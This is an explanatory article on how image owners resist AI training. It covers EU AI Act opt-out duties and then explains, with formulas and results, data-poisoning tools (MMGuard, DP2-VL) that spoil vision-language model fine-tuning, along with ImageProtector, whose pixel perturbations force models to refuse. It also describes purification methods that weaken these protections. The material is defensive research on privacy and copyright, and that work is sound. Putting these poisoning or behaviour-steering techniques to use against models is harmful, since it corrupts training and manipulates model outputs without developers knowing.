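Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act makes respecting opt-out signals a legal duty for providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is anyone who places such a model on the EU market under their own name. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, must identify and respect the reservations that rightholders make under the text and data mining exception, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. The duty began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it covers companies outside the EU and providers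 of free, open models, so Alibaba, for example, must comply if it offers Qwen3-VL for download in Europe. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the duty. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to complying with other suitable machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted or an EU process has identified. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Article 53 still applies to Meta, because the Commission's AI Office supervises all providers (European Commission, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative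 resolution on copyright*, 2026).

Signatories still have no list of opt-out protocols beyond robots.txt. The Commission consulted on seven, and CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* describes strong disagreement among the replies. Participants disagreed again at a workshop in June 2026, and the Commission postponed the next one. According to Lawenda, it had published no list by October 2026. A photographer who relies on the Data Mining field or on TDMRep can therefore argue that Article 53 protects the objection, but can't point to a list that includes either method.

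The robots.txt commitment, as quoted by Open Future (2026), is also limited to crawlers that compile data for mining and training, including those that others run on a signatory's behalf. Using a zip file of pictures that a stranger scraped in 2022 involves no new crawl. The duty in Article 53 is broad enough to cover such a file, but the signatory would have to find out which rights each picture's owner had reserved, and without the pictures' web addresses it would have no starting point for that search.

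### Most fine-tuners fall below the threshold

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's obligations then cover only the modification. The guidelines aren't binding, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the threshold as an indicative criterion. It also notes that the guidelines don't address a series of smaller modifications that together exceed a third.

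Many fine-tuners can't know how much computing power it took to train the original model. The guidelines give fixed figures for these cases, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The figure for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps in training), or about 3.3 × 10²². The figure for the most powerful class of models is a hundred times higher.

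Rao's 19-minute fine-tuning run on photographs of concrete shows how far away that is. Suppose the graphics card managed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is generous:

$$19 \times 60 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18}$$

This is about 29,000 times less than the lower fixed figure. The same card would have to run at full speed for more than a year to reach that figure.

The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. A factory that adapts a model to inspect its own welds would gain little from drawing up a copyright policy, and the cost might stop it from trying. But the threshold is based on computing power, which has little to do with the harm to a data owner. A fine-tuner can train a model to name the members of a small orchestra from a few hundred scraped portraits, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining.

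Copyright law still applies below the threshold. If Weil has validly reserved his rights, a company in the EU that copies the portrait can't rely on the general text and data mining exception, however short its training run. (Kneschke v LAION dealt with which signals count as valid. Research organisations have a separate exception that applies despite any reservation.) But the AI Office can investigate a provider that ignores opt-outs, whereas Weil has to find a small fine-tuner himself and sue. He also can't look for the portrait in a training-data summary, because only providers have to publish one.

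Berg's position is even weaker, because only Weil can reserve rights in the portrait, and Berg has to rely on data-protection law. If someone saves eighteen pictures of Berg by hand from a browser to fine-tune a model, no crawler is involved, so they have no reason to check robots.txt.

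## MMGuard: altering images and captions so that fine-tuning on them fails

Robots.txt files and metadata fields work only if the person collecting the images respects them. An owner can instead alter an image and its text before publishing them, so that a model fine-tuned on them learns little that is useful. MMGuard, a tool that Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, does this by changing the pixels slightly and inserting a few words into the text.

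### Unlearnable examples

MMGuard produces unlearnable examples, which are samples altered so that a model trained on them performs poorly on unaltered data. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 paper by Huang and colleagues on image classifiers. The owner adds a perturbation to each image, meaning a change to the pixels that people should hardly notice. One might expect the best perturbation to make the image hard to learn from. Huang and colleagues did the opposite and made it as easy as possible to fit:

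$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;\ x_i+\delta_i,\ t_i,\ y_i) \qquad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ at every pixel}$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *δᵢ* for the perturbation of image *xᵢ*, *ε* for the largest change allowed, and *ℓ* for the training loss on one sample. In the inner minimisation, the fine-tuner trains the model, searching for the weights with the lowest loss. In the outer one, the owner searches for perturbations that lower the loss further. Researchers call this a min-min problem because both sides minimise the same loss.

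This helps the owner because each training step changes the model's weights in proportion to the remaining error. If the model can predict the answer from the noise alone, hardly any error remains, and the weights that respond to the picture's content barely change. The finished model then does badly on pictures without the noise.

A toy classifier with two inputs shows the effect. It has to tell cellos from double basses. The input *c* measures the content of the picture and is +1 for every cello and −1 for every bass. The input *n* measures the owner's noise. It is +5 in protected cello pictures, −5 in protected bass pictures and 0 in unaltered ones. The score is

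$$s = w_c\,c + w_n\,n, \qquad p(\text{cello}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Both weights start at zero. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so *w*ₙ grows five times as fast as *w*꜀. Suppose training stops once the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, which takes a score of about 4.6. Then

$$w_c + 5w_n = 4.6 \quad\text{and}\quad w_n = 5w_c, \quad\text{so}\quad w_c = 4.6/26 \approx 0.18$$

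For an unaltered cello picture, the score is only 0.18 and the probability 0.54. The correct answer is still more likely, but an odd camera angle could change that. If the model had trained on unaltered pictures to the same confidence, *w*꜀ would be 4.6 and the probability 0.99.

Now suppose the model has already learned something about cellos before fine-tuning, so *w*꜀ starts at 3. It gives an unaltered cello a probability of 0.95, and training on protected pictures doesn't reduce that. In this toy example, the noise can stop the model from learning something new but can't remove what it has already learned. This is roughly why fine-tuning a VLM is harder to disrupt than training a new model.

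The method works very well against new models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) retested it in *T2UE* on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A classifier trained on the original pictures reached 90.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 15.4% when the training pictures carried noise computed separately for each one, compared with 10% for guessing.

### From class labels to captions

A classifier's training images share a few labels, so one noise pattern can accompany "cat" in thousands of images. CLIP-type models train on image-text pairs whose captions nearly all differ, which makes a common shortcut harder to create. *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds three or five trigger words to the start of each caption and optimises them together with the noise. One caption produced by this method, MEM, reads "Conde matsu grinding a man and two dogs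 in the snow." On the photo collection Flickr30k, a CLIP model trained from scratch on the original pairs found a matching caption among its first ten results 46.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for one trained on protected pairs. T2UE computes the noise from the caption alone, so owners who need an outside service to compute it don't have to upload the image. In a similar test, it lowered the score from 49.3% to 18.2%. Protection against fine-tuning was less reliable. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three of OpenAI's pretrained CLIP models on protected celebrity portraits paired with invented names. They had computed the protection on one architecture, and it worked on that architecture and a closely related one. The third model, a vision transformer, scored 93.3%, compared with 94.0% without protection.

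### How MMGuard alters a pair

Zhao and colleagues assume that the owner publishes images with a question and an answer. MMGuard alters the image and the question but not the answer.

Each colour value in a digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255, and by default MMGuard may change it by at most 8. To find the changes, the software feeds the picture to a surrogate model, a downloadable VLM that stands in for the fine-tuner's. It computes the loss and works out, for every colour value, whether a slightly higher or lower number would reduce it. It then moves each value one level in that direction and cuts off whatever exceeds the limit:

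$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{\pm 8/255}\big(\delta - \tfrac{1}{255}\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell)\big)$$

VLMs resize and round an image before encoding it, and rounding has no usable gradient. MMGuard therefore replaces such steps with smooth approximations when it calculates gradients.

By default, MMGuard also inserts up to five tokens into the question. A word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can, so the software uses the gradient to shortlist words that should lower the loss, then tries each one. It has to try them because a tokeniser may split an inserted word differently depending on its neighbours. One version of MMGuard inserted "Describe" into a question about whether a street photograph showed a dedicated bicycle lane, and another version inserted "Pent".

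### The two attention losses

Because a pretrained VLM may still recognise what is in the picture, MMGuard also changes the model's attention. In each layer of the language model, every token has attention weights, which add up to 1, over the tokens it can draw information from. The answer's attention went mostly to the road in the unaltered picture of the street, but to noisy patches in the sky when MMGuard was applied.

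Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of bringing this about. Bridge Path Hijack (BPH) prescribes where the attention should go. Let *S* be the tokens whose attention the owner wants to steer and *R* the tokens that should receive it. *Aₖ(S)* is the average attention of *S* in layer *k*, and *U_R* is a distribution spread evenly over *R*. The loss, averaged over *K* layers, is

$$\ell_{\text{mass}}(S,R) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U_R\ \|\ A_k(S)\big)$$

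The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*_KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. If *R* has two tokens and each receives 0.05 of the attention, it is ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3. If each receives 0.4, it falls to 0.22. BPH adds up three such terms:

$$\ell_{\text{BPH}} = \ell_{\text{mass}}(\text{trigger},\text{noisy patches}) + \ell_{\text{mass}}(\text{answer},\text{trigger}) + \ell_{\text{mass}}(\text{answer},\text{noisy patches})$$

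The first ties the inserted words to the altered parts of the image. The other two draw the answer's attention to both.

Contrastive Routing Shift (CRS) prescribes no destination. It only requires that the answer's attention differ from what it would be on the unaltered pair:

$$\ell_{\text{CRS}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A_k^{\text{clean}}(\text{answer})\ \|\ A_k^{\text{protected}}(\text{answer})\big)$$

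Because of the minus sign, a bigger difference gives a lower loss. CRS is meant for cases where the fine-tuner's model may combine image and text differently from the surrogate.

Zhao and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for BPH. If ℓ_mass from the answer to a planted target is at most *η*, then on average at least 1 − √(*η*/2) of the answer's attention goes to that target. For *η* = 0.08, this is 80%. They conclude that the attention must change by at least that much on unaltered input, where the target is missing. This is sound for trigger words, but the noisy patches are still in the clean picture, only without the noise, and Zhao and colleagues define them as missing in the proof. The theorem also covers only the shift in attention and does not directly address accuracy, so the evidence that MMGuard works has to come from the experiments.

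### Surrogates and alternating optimisation

MMGuard minimises the training loss plus a weighted attention loss, averaged over all the surrogate models. For tests on unknown models, Zhao and colleagues used two surrogates, Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4, reasoning that noise effective against two different designs is more likely to work on a third.

In principle, the owner would have to fine-tune every surrogate fully after each small change to the data. MMGuard approximates this by training the surrogates for a few LoRA steps in each round on the current version of the protected data. It then adjusts the pixels, swaps trigger words where that lowers the loss, and discards the LoRA weights. Protection was weaker without this brief training. Fine-tuned models averaged about 73% over the six test sets under BPH when the surrogates got no training steps, compared with 65% when they got one. More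 steps gave slightly worse protection.

BPH and CRS also have "Max" variants, which reverse the sign of the training loss and so make the samples hard to fit. On DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, the fine-tuner's loss with these variants levelled off between 1 and 10, compared with 0.14 on clean data. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary variants where the fine-tuner is likely to discard samples with a high loss. But on the reasoning test MMStar, the ordinary variants brought the loss below 0.001, compared with about 0.01 on clean data, so a careful fine-tuner could filter out suspiciously easy samples too.

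### Results when the owner knows the model

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nine open VLMs on protected and unprotected versions of six question sets, then measured their accuracy on unaltered test questions. The sets cover everyday scenes (RealWorldQA), visual reasoning (MMStar), school science (ScienceQA), radiology (VQA-RAD), text in photographs (TextVQA), and documents (DocVQA).

If the owner knows exactly which model the fine-tuner will use, the protection can be strong. With Qwen3-VL-4B as both surrogate and target, accuracy on TextVQA was about 87% after clean fine-tuning, compared with 78% with BPH, 73% with CRS and 58% with BPH-Max. On several datasets, the model was no better than before fine-tuning, or was worse. On ScienceQA and VQA-RAD, where a model can often answer from general knowledge, accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points.

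The protection is less effective when the data owner knows only the model's family. Protection computed on Qwen3-VL-4B lowered the scores of larger and smaller Qwen3-VL models by 4 to 10 points on the sets that depend most on the image. The older Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder and projector, lost 0 to 5 points.

The effect varied somewhat with the fine-tuning method. When only the projector was trainable, the model scored 74% on TextVQA with clean data and 65% with BPH. Updating every weight narrowed the gap, but TextVQA and DocVQA scores still fell by 5 to 15 points.

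### Results when the owner doesn't

An owner usually doesn't know which model a stranger will fine-tune, so Zhao and colleagues also tested five models from other families. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a few combinations, with BPH as the protection. The last column gives the share of the improvement from clean fine-tuning that the fine-tuner still got from protected data.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After protected fine-tuning | Gain kept |
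|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TextVQA | 14.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 91% |
| GLM, DocVQA | 0.0 | 76.5 | 68.5 | 90% |
| LLaVA, MMStar | 34.3 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 51% |
| Gemma, ScienceQA | 76.5 | 84.5 | 78.5 | 25% |
| InternVL, RealWorldQA | 54.9 | 60.8 | 54.9 | 0% |

Clean fine-tuning raised Llama's TextVQA score from 14.5 to 82.0, a gain of 67.5 points. Fine-tuning on protected data raised it to 76.0, a gain of 61.5 points, or 91% as much. Somebody who scraped this data to build a model that reads signs would therefore still get one. For InternVL on RealWorldQA, protection removed the whole gain, but that gain was small, at nine more correct answers out of 153.

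Over all 30 combinations of model and test set, clean fine-tuning added 24.2 points on average, and BPH removed 5.0 of those points. BPH cancelled the gain completely in four combinations, all of which had gained less than 6 points from clean fine-tuning.

With only 153 test questions, a score around 60% has a standard error of about 4 points, nearly as large as a typical drop, so individual results are uncertain. The overall effect still looks real, because accuracy fell in all 30 combinations, with both CRS and BPH.

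The attention losses account for nearly half of this effect. Without them, noise and trigger words together reduced accuracy by 2.8 points on average, and noise alone reduced it by 2.4. In some cases, noise alone helped the fine-tuner. Llama scored 61.4% on RealWorldQA after training on noisy images and 56.6% after training on clean ones. The difference comes to about seven questions, too few to rule out chance. Zhao and colleagues insist that it isn't chance, and argue that a model that relies on the untouched text can benefit from disturbed images because the disturbance keeps it from memorising irrelevant detail. Their explanation is plausible, since developers often add random noise for the same purpose. An owner who protects only the image therefore can't count on even a small benefit.

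### How much of the gain is answer format

Llama's 14.5% on TextVQA may understate how well it could read text in images. TextVQA, DocVQA, VQA-RAD and RealWorldQA accept an answer only if, after some tidying up, it exactly matches a reference answer. A correct full sentence gets no credit if the reference is a single word. GLM scored 0.0% on three of these sets before fine-tuning, and Llama scored 0.0% on VQA-RAD. VQA-RAD includes yes/no questions, which a model could often get right by guessing if it answered in one word. A score of exactly zero is therefore much more likely to reflect the format of the answers than a lack of knowledge. GLM was also a base model, not yet trained to follow instructions.

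Fine-tuning quickly teaches a model the answer format, and MMGuard can do little to prevent this because it leaves the answers unchanged. A model learns to answer briefly from a few hundred short answers, however the images have been altered. Much of Llama's 67.5-point gain on TextVQA may come from learning the format.

This makes the 91% figure ambiguous. If, for illustration, 55 of the 67.5 points came from learning the format, only 12.5 came from learning to read pictures better, and the 6 points that BPH took away would be almost half of that. If the format accounted for little, BPH barely reduced the improvement in reading pictures. Fine-tuning Llama on unrelated pictures with equally short answers, and using the result as the starting point, would show how much the format contributed. InternVL's results offer a hint, because its high TextVQA score before fine-tuning suggests that it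 already had the format, and with BPH it lost its small gain and finished a point below where it started.

The distinction hardly matters to a company that has licensed nothing and wants a working product, because a model with 76% accuracy is useful however it reached that figure. It matters more to an owner who wants to keep the expertise in the labels from spreading, because the answers to a radiologist's questions are more valuable than their format, which a fine-tuner could easily get elsewhere.

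### Compression, blurring and mixing

A fine-tuner who suspects that data is protected can process it to remove the protection, which researchers call purification. Zhao and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring and other changes to the images, and also removed punctuation and normalised case and spacing in the text. The text changes made almost no difference because the trigger words are ordinary strings of letters, which survive this processing. The image changes weakened the protection but didn't remove it. On TextVQA and DocVQA, models trained on protected data still scored 4 to 10 points below models trained on clean data processed the same way.

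Purification also hurts the fine-tuner's results. JPEG compression alone lowered the clean TextVQA score from about 87% to 77%, roughly the same drop that BPH caused without compression. A fine-tuner therefore gains nothing by compressing everything as a precaution.

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, compression and blurring at the strength they used didn't remove enough of the protection to defeat it. They argue that standard processing can't remove it because it lies in the route that attention takes, not in the pixels. This is hard to accept as stated, because a pattern in the pixels causes the attention to shift, and a filter that removed the pattern would also remove the shift. Later work on image protections in general suggests that a determined opponent can do better than the processing they tested.

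Mixing in other people's unprotected pictures is an easier way to weaken the protection, and most fine-tuners do it without thinking of protection. In the MMGuard tests, accuracy on TextVQA was about 75% at the lowest share of protected samples and 71% when every sample was protected. On DocVQA, it fell from 61% to 56%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as useful protection even for owners who control only part of the data. Owners of a small part benefit less, since most of the harm to the model appears only when protected samples are common.

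The same thing happened with T2UE, but more drastically. When Ma and colleagues protected 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the classifier still reached 68% accuracy because it could learn most of what it needed from the unprotected 20%. Accuracy fell to 10% only when they protected all the images.

These tests all measure how well the model answers questions about new pictures in general, which is not quite what a single owner wants to know. Anna Berg would want to know whether the model learned her name from her portrait, and Jonas Weil whether it learned anything from his photographs. Even if the model does well overall, it might learn nothing useful from a protected sample, because it fits that sample through the noise and learns the skill from other samples. The protection could then work for Weil without hurting the fine-tuner. Checking this would require a test on facts that appear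 only in the protected samples. Work on personal photos comes closer to doing that.

### What it does to the picture and the text

At the default strength, the altered images have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 34.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of 5 levels out of 255. Three people and three language models rated 60 protected pairs on a scale from 1 to 3. The images averaged 2.52 for naturalness, where 2 means mild artefacts and 3 means none, compared with 3.00 for the originals, so the raters noticed artefacts in many of the images. That may be fine for a product photo on a website, but a portrait photographer who sells on quality will probably want to check each file before releasing it.

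The owner can get more protection by allowing larger, more visible changes to the images. When each colour value could change by at most 1 or 2 levels, accuracy after fine-tuning averaged 74 to 78% over the six test sets, which is hardly any protection. Accuracy fell to 64 to 66% with a limit of 4 or 8 levels, and to 46 to 48% with a limit of 16, but at 16 the damage to the images was plainly visible.

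The text is degraded more, with its naturalness rating falling from 2.86 to about 1.6, where 1 means the text has clearly random or disruptive words. The raters still found most of the questions answerable, giving them an average of 2.33, compared with 2.73 for the originals. Seven trigger tokens protected much better than five but would make the text even stranger. If Weil put "Conde matsu grinding" in front of the alt text on his website, a blind visitor's screen reader would read those words aloud. Liu and colleagues found that a language model could choose more natural triggers, such as "Next, suddenly", but these gave somewhat less protection.

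Altered data also reaches people the owner doesn't want to stop. Zhao and colleagues mention accessibility tools that developers fine-tune on pictures supplied by users. Paying customers are easier to accommodate, since the owner can send them the original files with the licence.

### Computing time

The cost of MMGuard grows in proportion to the number of samples, surrogates and rounds. For *n* samples, *M* surrogates, *R* rounds and *Q* training steps per round, it is roughly

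$$R \times n \times M \times (Q+1)$$

passes forwards and backwards through a VLM. With five rounds, two surrogates and one training step, each picture takes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 passes. The search for trigger words comes on top, and so does any further adjustment of the pixels within a round. A fine-tuner who goes over the data ten times needs only ten passes per picture, so the owner can end up spending more on computing than the person the protection is aimed at.

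This is practical for a news agency or a hospital with a few thousand images. The owner has to process the images only once, before publication, and visitors to the site notice no delay. A photographer without a suitable graphics card would have to upload the unprotected files to somebody else's service, which is the problem T2UE was meant to solve.

### Who controls the text

MMGuard depends on the owner controlling the text that the model receives with each image. This is realistic for someone who publishes a complete set of questions and answers, such as a hospital releasing annotated X-rays, but much less so for someone who posts a photograph on a web page.

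Training sets like FineVision use existing captions as answers to stock instructions. If Weil adds trigger words to the caption of Berg's portrait, they end up in the answer, which the model learns to produce. But MMGuard needs them in the question, where they can draw attention away from the content. The fine-tuner supplies the question, and Weil has no access to it.

Recaptioning would delete the trigger words. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but it would probably weaken the protection a great deal. BPH ties the answer to the trigger words and the noise, so without the words, two of its three attention terms serve no purpose. The noise may also stop providing a shortcut, because MMGuard computed it to make one particular answer easy to predict, and recaptioning changes that answer. The noise would probably not disrupt the captioning model itself, because it is designed to spoil training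 rather than mislead a trained model.

The nearest evidence comes from MEM. Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model on images with MEM's noise but left the trigger words out of the captions. The noise alone gave almost no protection: on Flickr30k, the model found a matching caption among its first ten results 47.6% of the time, compared with 49.3% for a model trained on unprotected pairs. They also tried machine-written captions with T2UE, as a stand-in for the different ways users might describe a picture. But even the unprotected model in that test reached only 8.1% on Flickr30k, so little can be concluded from it about recaptioning.

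One of MMGuard's own tests is more encouraging. When Zhao and colleagues left out the trigger, average accuracy after fine-tuning was about 69%, compared with 66% for the full version. Leaving out the noise instead raised it to 72%, so the noise seems to contribute more to the protection than the trigger does. In the test without the trigger, however, the software computed the noise for trigger-free text and the answers stayed the same, whereas a fine-tuner who recaptions the images changes the text after the owner has added the noise.

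Weil might therefore do better to leave his caption alone and compute noise for the image only, perhaps against several captions that a model could plausibly write for it. Nobody in these studies tried that with a VLM, and the 2.4-point average for noise alone is a reason to keep expectations low. The noise also wouldn't protect the copy of the portrait that is already on the blog. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuner can get around MMGuard by using any unprotected copy, and most photographers have years of unprotected pictures online.

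## DP2-VL: keeping a model from learning who is in private photos

Someone who wants a VLM to recognise Anna Berg can save her photos from a social network and write their own captions, with her name, the car she owns and the name of the man next to her. MMGuard is a poor fit for this case because part of its protection lies in words that the owner adds to the text. Miao and colleagues designed DP2-VL for this case in March 2026. It changes only the pixels, and the owner doesn't need to know what anyone will write about the picture.

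DP2-VL calls the threat identity-affiliation learning. A fine-tuner trains a VLM on a few private photos of a person, paired with descriptions that connect the face to the person's belongings and relationships. If the fine-tuner then makes the model public, anyone who uploads a new photo of that person can retrieve those details. Webster (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit identifying people from photos and say their models will refuse to do it. Those rules don't bind someone who runs an open model on a rented GPU.

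### What an unprotected model gives away

The test data cover seven scenarios: identity alone, ownership, classmates, colleagues, couples, families and friends. Each scenario has ten people and about 25 images per person, each with a description. The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and LoRA at rank 128.

Miao and colleagues tested models on new photos, using both brief and more complex questions. They measured the identity rate, which is how often a model identifies the person correctly, and the affiliation rate, which is how often it gives the right belonging or relationship. Without protection, LLaVA identified the person in 94 to 95% of cases. Two other open models, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, also learned to connect faces with private details.

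Removing a face from a model that has already learned it is difficult, which is a good reason to try to prevent the learning. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined methods for making VLMs forget people. Several stopped a model from naming a person on request but didn't consistently suppress recognition under other kinds of prompt.

### Turning the features round

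The language model in a VLM receives only what the encoder *E* and the projector *P* make of a picture, so DP2-VL attacks their output. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between the projected features of the altered photo and those of the original:

$$c = \cos\big(P(E(x+\delta)),\ P(E(x))\big)$$

For an unaltered photo, *c* is 1. The software tries to push it down towards −1, where the features would point in the opposite direction. It also builds a target by reversing the sign of the original features and scaling them to a standard length. If *c*′ is the altered photo's similarity to that target, the loss is

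$$\ell = e^{\alpha c} - \beta \log\left(\frac{c'+1}{2} + \xi\right)$$

with *α* = 10 and *β* = 1. The constant *ξ* is tiny and only keeps the logarithm finite. The first term penalises any remaining similarity to the original, and the second rewards similarity to the target. Since *c*′ is close to −*c*, the loss is about 1.7 when the features are at right angles to the original (*c* = 0) and about 0.3 at *c* = −0.5. The two terms ask for nearly the same thing, and the software uses only the sign of the gradient, so simply minimising *c* would probably work about as well.

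As in MMGuard, the software adjusts the photo's colour values in small steps, changing each value by at most 8 levels in total. It takes a thousand steps per photo, and each step uses only the encoder and projector, which are much smaller than the language model. The software starts from a slightly randomised copy of the photo because *c* is at its maximum for the original, where the gradient gives no direction.

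Before computing the features at each step, the software also randomly blurs, resizes, crops or partly covers the current version of the image, or adds noise to it. The optimisation therefore favours patterns that still work after some alteration over those that work only on one exact set of pixels.

Unlike MMGuard, which gives the model an easy shortcut to the right answer, DP2-VL doesn't involve the answer. During fine-tuning, the model learns to link Berg's name to features that no ordinary photo of her produces. It can then fit its training photos very well and still fail to recognise her in a snapshot taken in the street.

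### How well it works when the owner knows the model

When every training photo carried the noise, LLaVA identified people in 2.1% of cases with brief questions and 7.2% with complex ones. The rates were 3.1% and 8.3% for Qwen-VL, and 5.2% and 11.2% for MiniGPT-v2. Guessing at random among the ten names would be right about 10% of the time. Private details leaked somewhat more often. The highest rate for Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2 was 22%, when MiniGPT-v2 answered complex questions about what people owned.

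Miao and colleagues computed the noise separately for each model, though they present the results as generalisation across models. The recipe worked on three models whose weights the owner can download, but the results don't show that a photo protected for LLaVA stays protected when somebody fine-tunes Qwen-VL on it.

Ordinary image processing weakens the protection without removing it. With brief questions, LLaVA's identity rate was 3% after resizing, 7% after covering part of the picture, 19% after random cropping and 32% after the stronger of two blurs. The protection had been optimised to withstand all of these, so they are a fairly easy test. JPEG compression, which wasn't part of the optimisation, raised the rate to between 17% and 24%, depending on quality. A short run of DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an image generator, raised it to 28%. A longer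 run raised it to only 22%, possibly because it also distorts the face.

With heavy blurring, the fine-tuned model tended to repeat details from its training captions whatever photo it received, which these success rates don't capture. The noise can stop a model from linking Berg's car to her face, but the caption about her car is still in the training data, and the model may repeat it to anyone.

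A fine-tuner might also crop each picture to the face before training, as developers of face-recognition systems routinely do. In *Unlearnable Faces*, Oh, Park and Lee (2026) pasted faces into larger scenes and trained recognisers from scratch on 25 people. After the photos were cropped and shrunk, a recogniser trained on unprotected photos reached 72.8% accuracy, and one trained on photos covered in standard unlearnable noise reached 70.1%. Cropping discards the noise outside the face, and shrinking averages away most of the fine-grained noise that remains. Their own method simulates both steps while computing the noise, which lowered accuracy to 6.8%, or to 20.8% if the photos were JPEG-compressed first.

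These recognisers weren't VLMs, and DP2-VL does simulate random crops. But cutting a small face out of a group photo is probably harsher than the crops Miao and colleagues tried. An owner who expects faces to be cropped this way would do well to use the simulated crop too.

### Photos without protection

Berg would have to protect nearly all her photos. The table shows LLaVA's identity rate (%) as the share of training photos that are protected rises.

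| Share protected | Brief questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| 20% | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| 40% | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| 60% | 58.6 | 76.0 |
| 80% | 50.7 | 66.5 |
| 100% | 2.1 | 7.2 |

Miao and colleagues call the protection meaningful even when only a moderate share of a person's photos is protected. That is generous, because a model that names the right person half the time is still a serious problem for that person. Most of the benefit comes from protecting the last fifth of the photos.

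Those last photos matter because a model can learn to name someone from very few pictures. Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on captioned pictures of Donald Trump and tested it on 200 others. It named him in 70% of tests after training on five pictures, 87.5% after ten and 96.5% after twenty. LLaVA's earlier training data very likely included Trump, so the model would probably name an unknown cellist less often after five pictures. Even so, one forgotten album from before Berg installed the tool could contain enough photos to train a model to identify someone.

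Older kinds of pixel noise did little in the same experiment. With twenty protected pictures, the model still named Trump in 83 to 90% of tests, and with a hundred the noise had almost no effect. Changing the captions worked much better. When a language model rewrote them to mention Joe Biden and leave out Trump, identification fell to 0% with twenty or more pictures. Like MMGuard's trigger words, this helps only if the fine-tuner keeps the owner's text. It also teaches the model to give one person's name for another's face, and the person whose name is used may object.

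Berg can't add noise to photos of her that other people post. Qiu and Kökciyan point out that social media users frequently share photos containing other people's faces without explicit consent. A friend who posts a picture of the orchestra's summer party publishes an unprotected image of everyone in it, and tags may name them. The couple, family and friend scenarios depend on pictures like this, so protecting one person's account works poorly in those cases. A social network could add the noise to every upload, but that would alter the pictures of many members who never asked for it.

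### The fine-tuner chooses the encoder

DP2-VL computes its noise for a particular encoder and projector, but the fine-tuner can use others. Miao and colleagues argue that a shift in one encoder may carry over to another because many VLMs rely on image encoders similar to CLIP. They may be right, but MEM's failure to carry over to a CLIP model with a different architecture is discouraging.

Owners are also at a disadvantage because they alter a photo once, before publishing it, while anyone who has saved a copy can wait for a better encoder. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter portraits so that face recognisers built on them misidentify the person. Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer worked against MagFace, a recognition model published in March 2021. LowKey failed against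 a recogniser that the researchers made by fine-tuning CLIP. Defeating the tools in this way did not require studying them.

A trainer who wants to study a protection tool can run it on public portraits and teach an encoder to produce similar features for the altered and unaltered versions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with Fawkes and LowKey, and the resulting models recognised people with high accuracy. The researchers also worry that a protection tool can leave people worse off because they post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

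An owner can reduce the risk by computing noise against several encoders at once, as MMGuard does with its surrogates, but can't include an encoder that doesn't exist yet. DP2-VL is therefore most useful against someone who fine-tunes a well-known model soon after collecting the photos. Berg shouldn't rely on it for pictures that would harm her five years from now.

### Protection against questions about a photo

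Suppose a stranger shows Berg's holiday picture to a VLM they haven't fine-tuned and asks where she was staying. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation with ImageProtector, which alters a photo so that the model refuses to discuss it.

The owner first has a language model write likely questions about the photo and picks a refusal *R*, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that request." The software then looks for the perturbation that makes this refusal most probable across the questions *Q* and the target models *M*:

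$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|M|\,|Q|}\sum_{m \in M}\sum_{q \in Q} -\log p_m(R \mid x+\delta,\ q) \qquad \text{with } |\delta| \le 8/255 \text{ at every pixel}$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the refusal as the target answer, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Across six open VLMs and four sets of pictures, the models refused to answer 95% of questions about the photo when the owner had guessed the exact question, and 86% when the owner had prepared only with general questions. In a small test with ten pictures, noise computed jointly for three models still made each one refuse 80 to 90% of the time.

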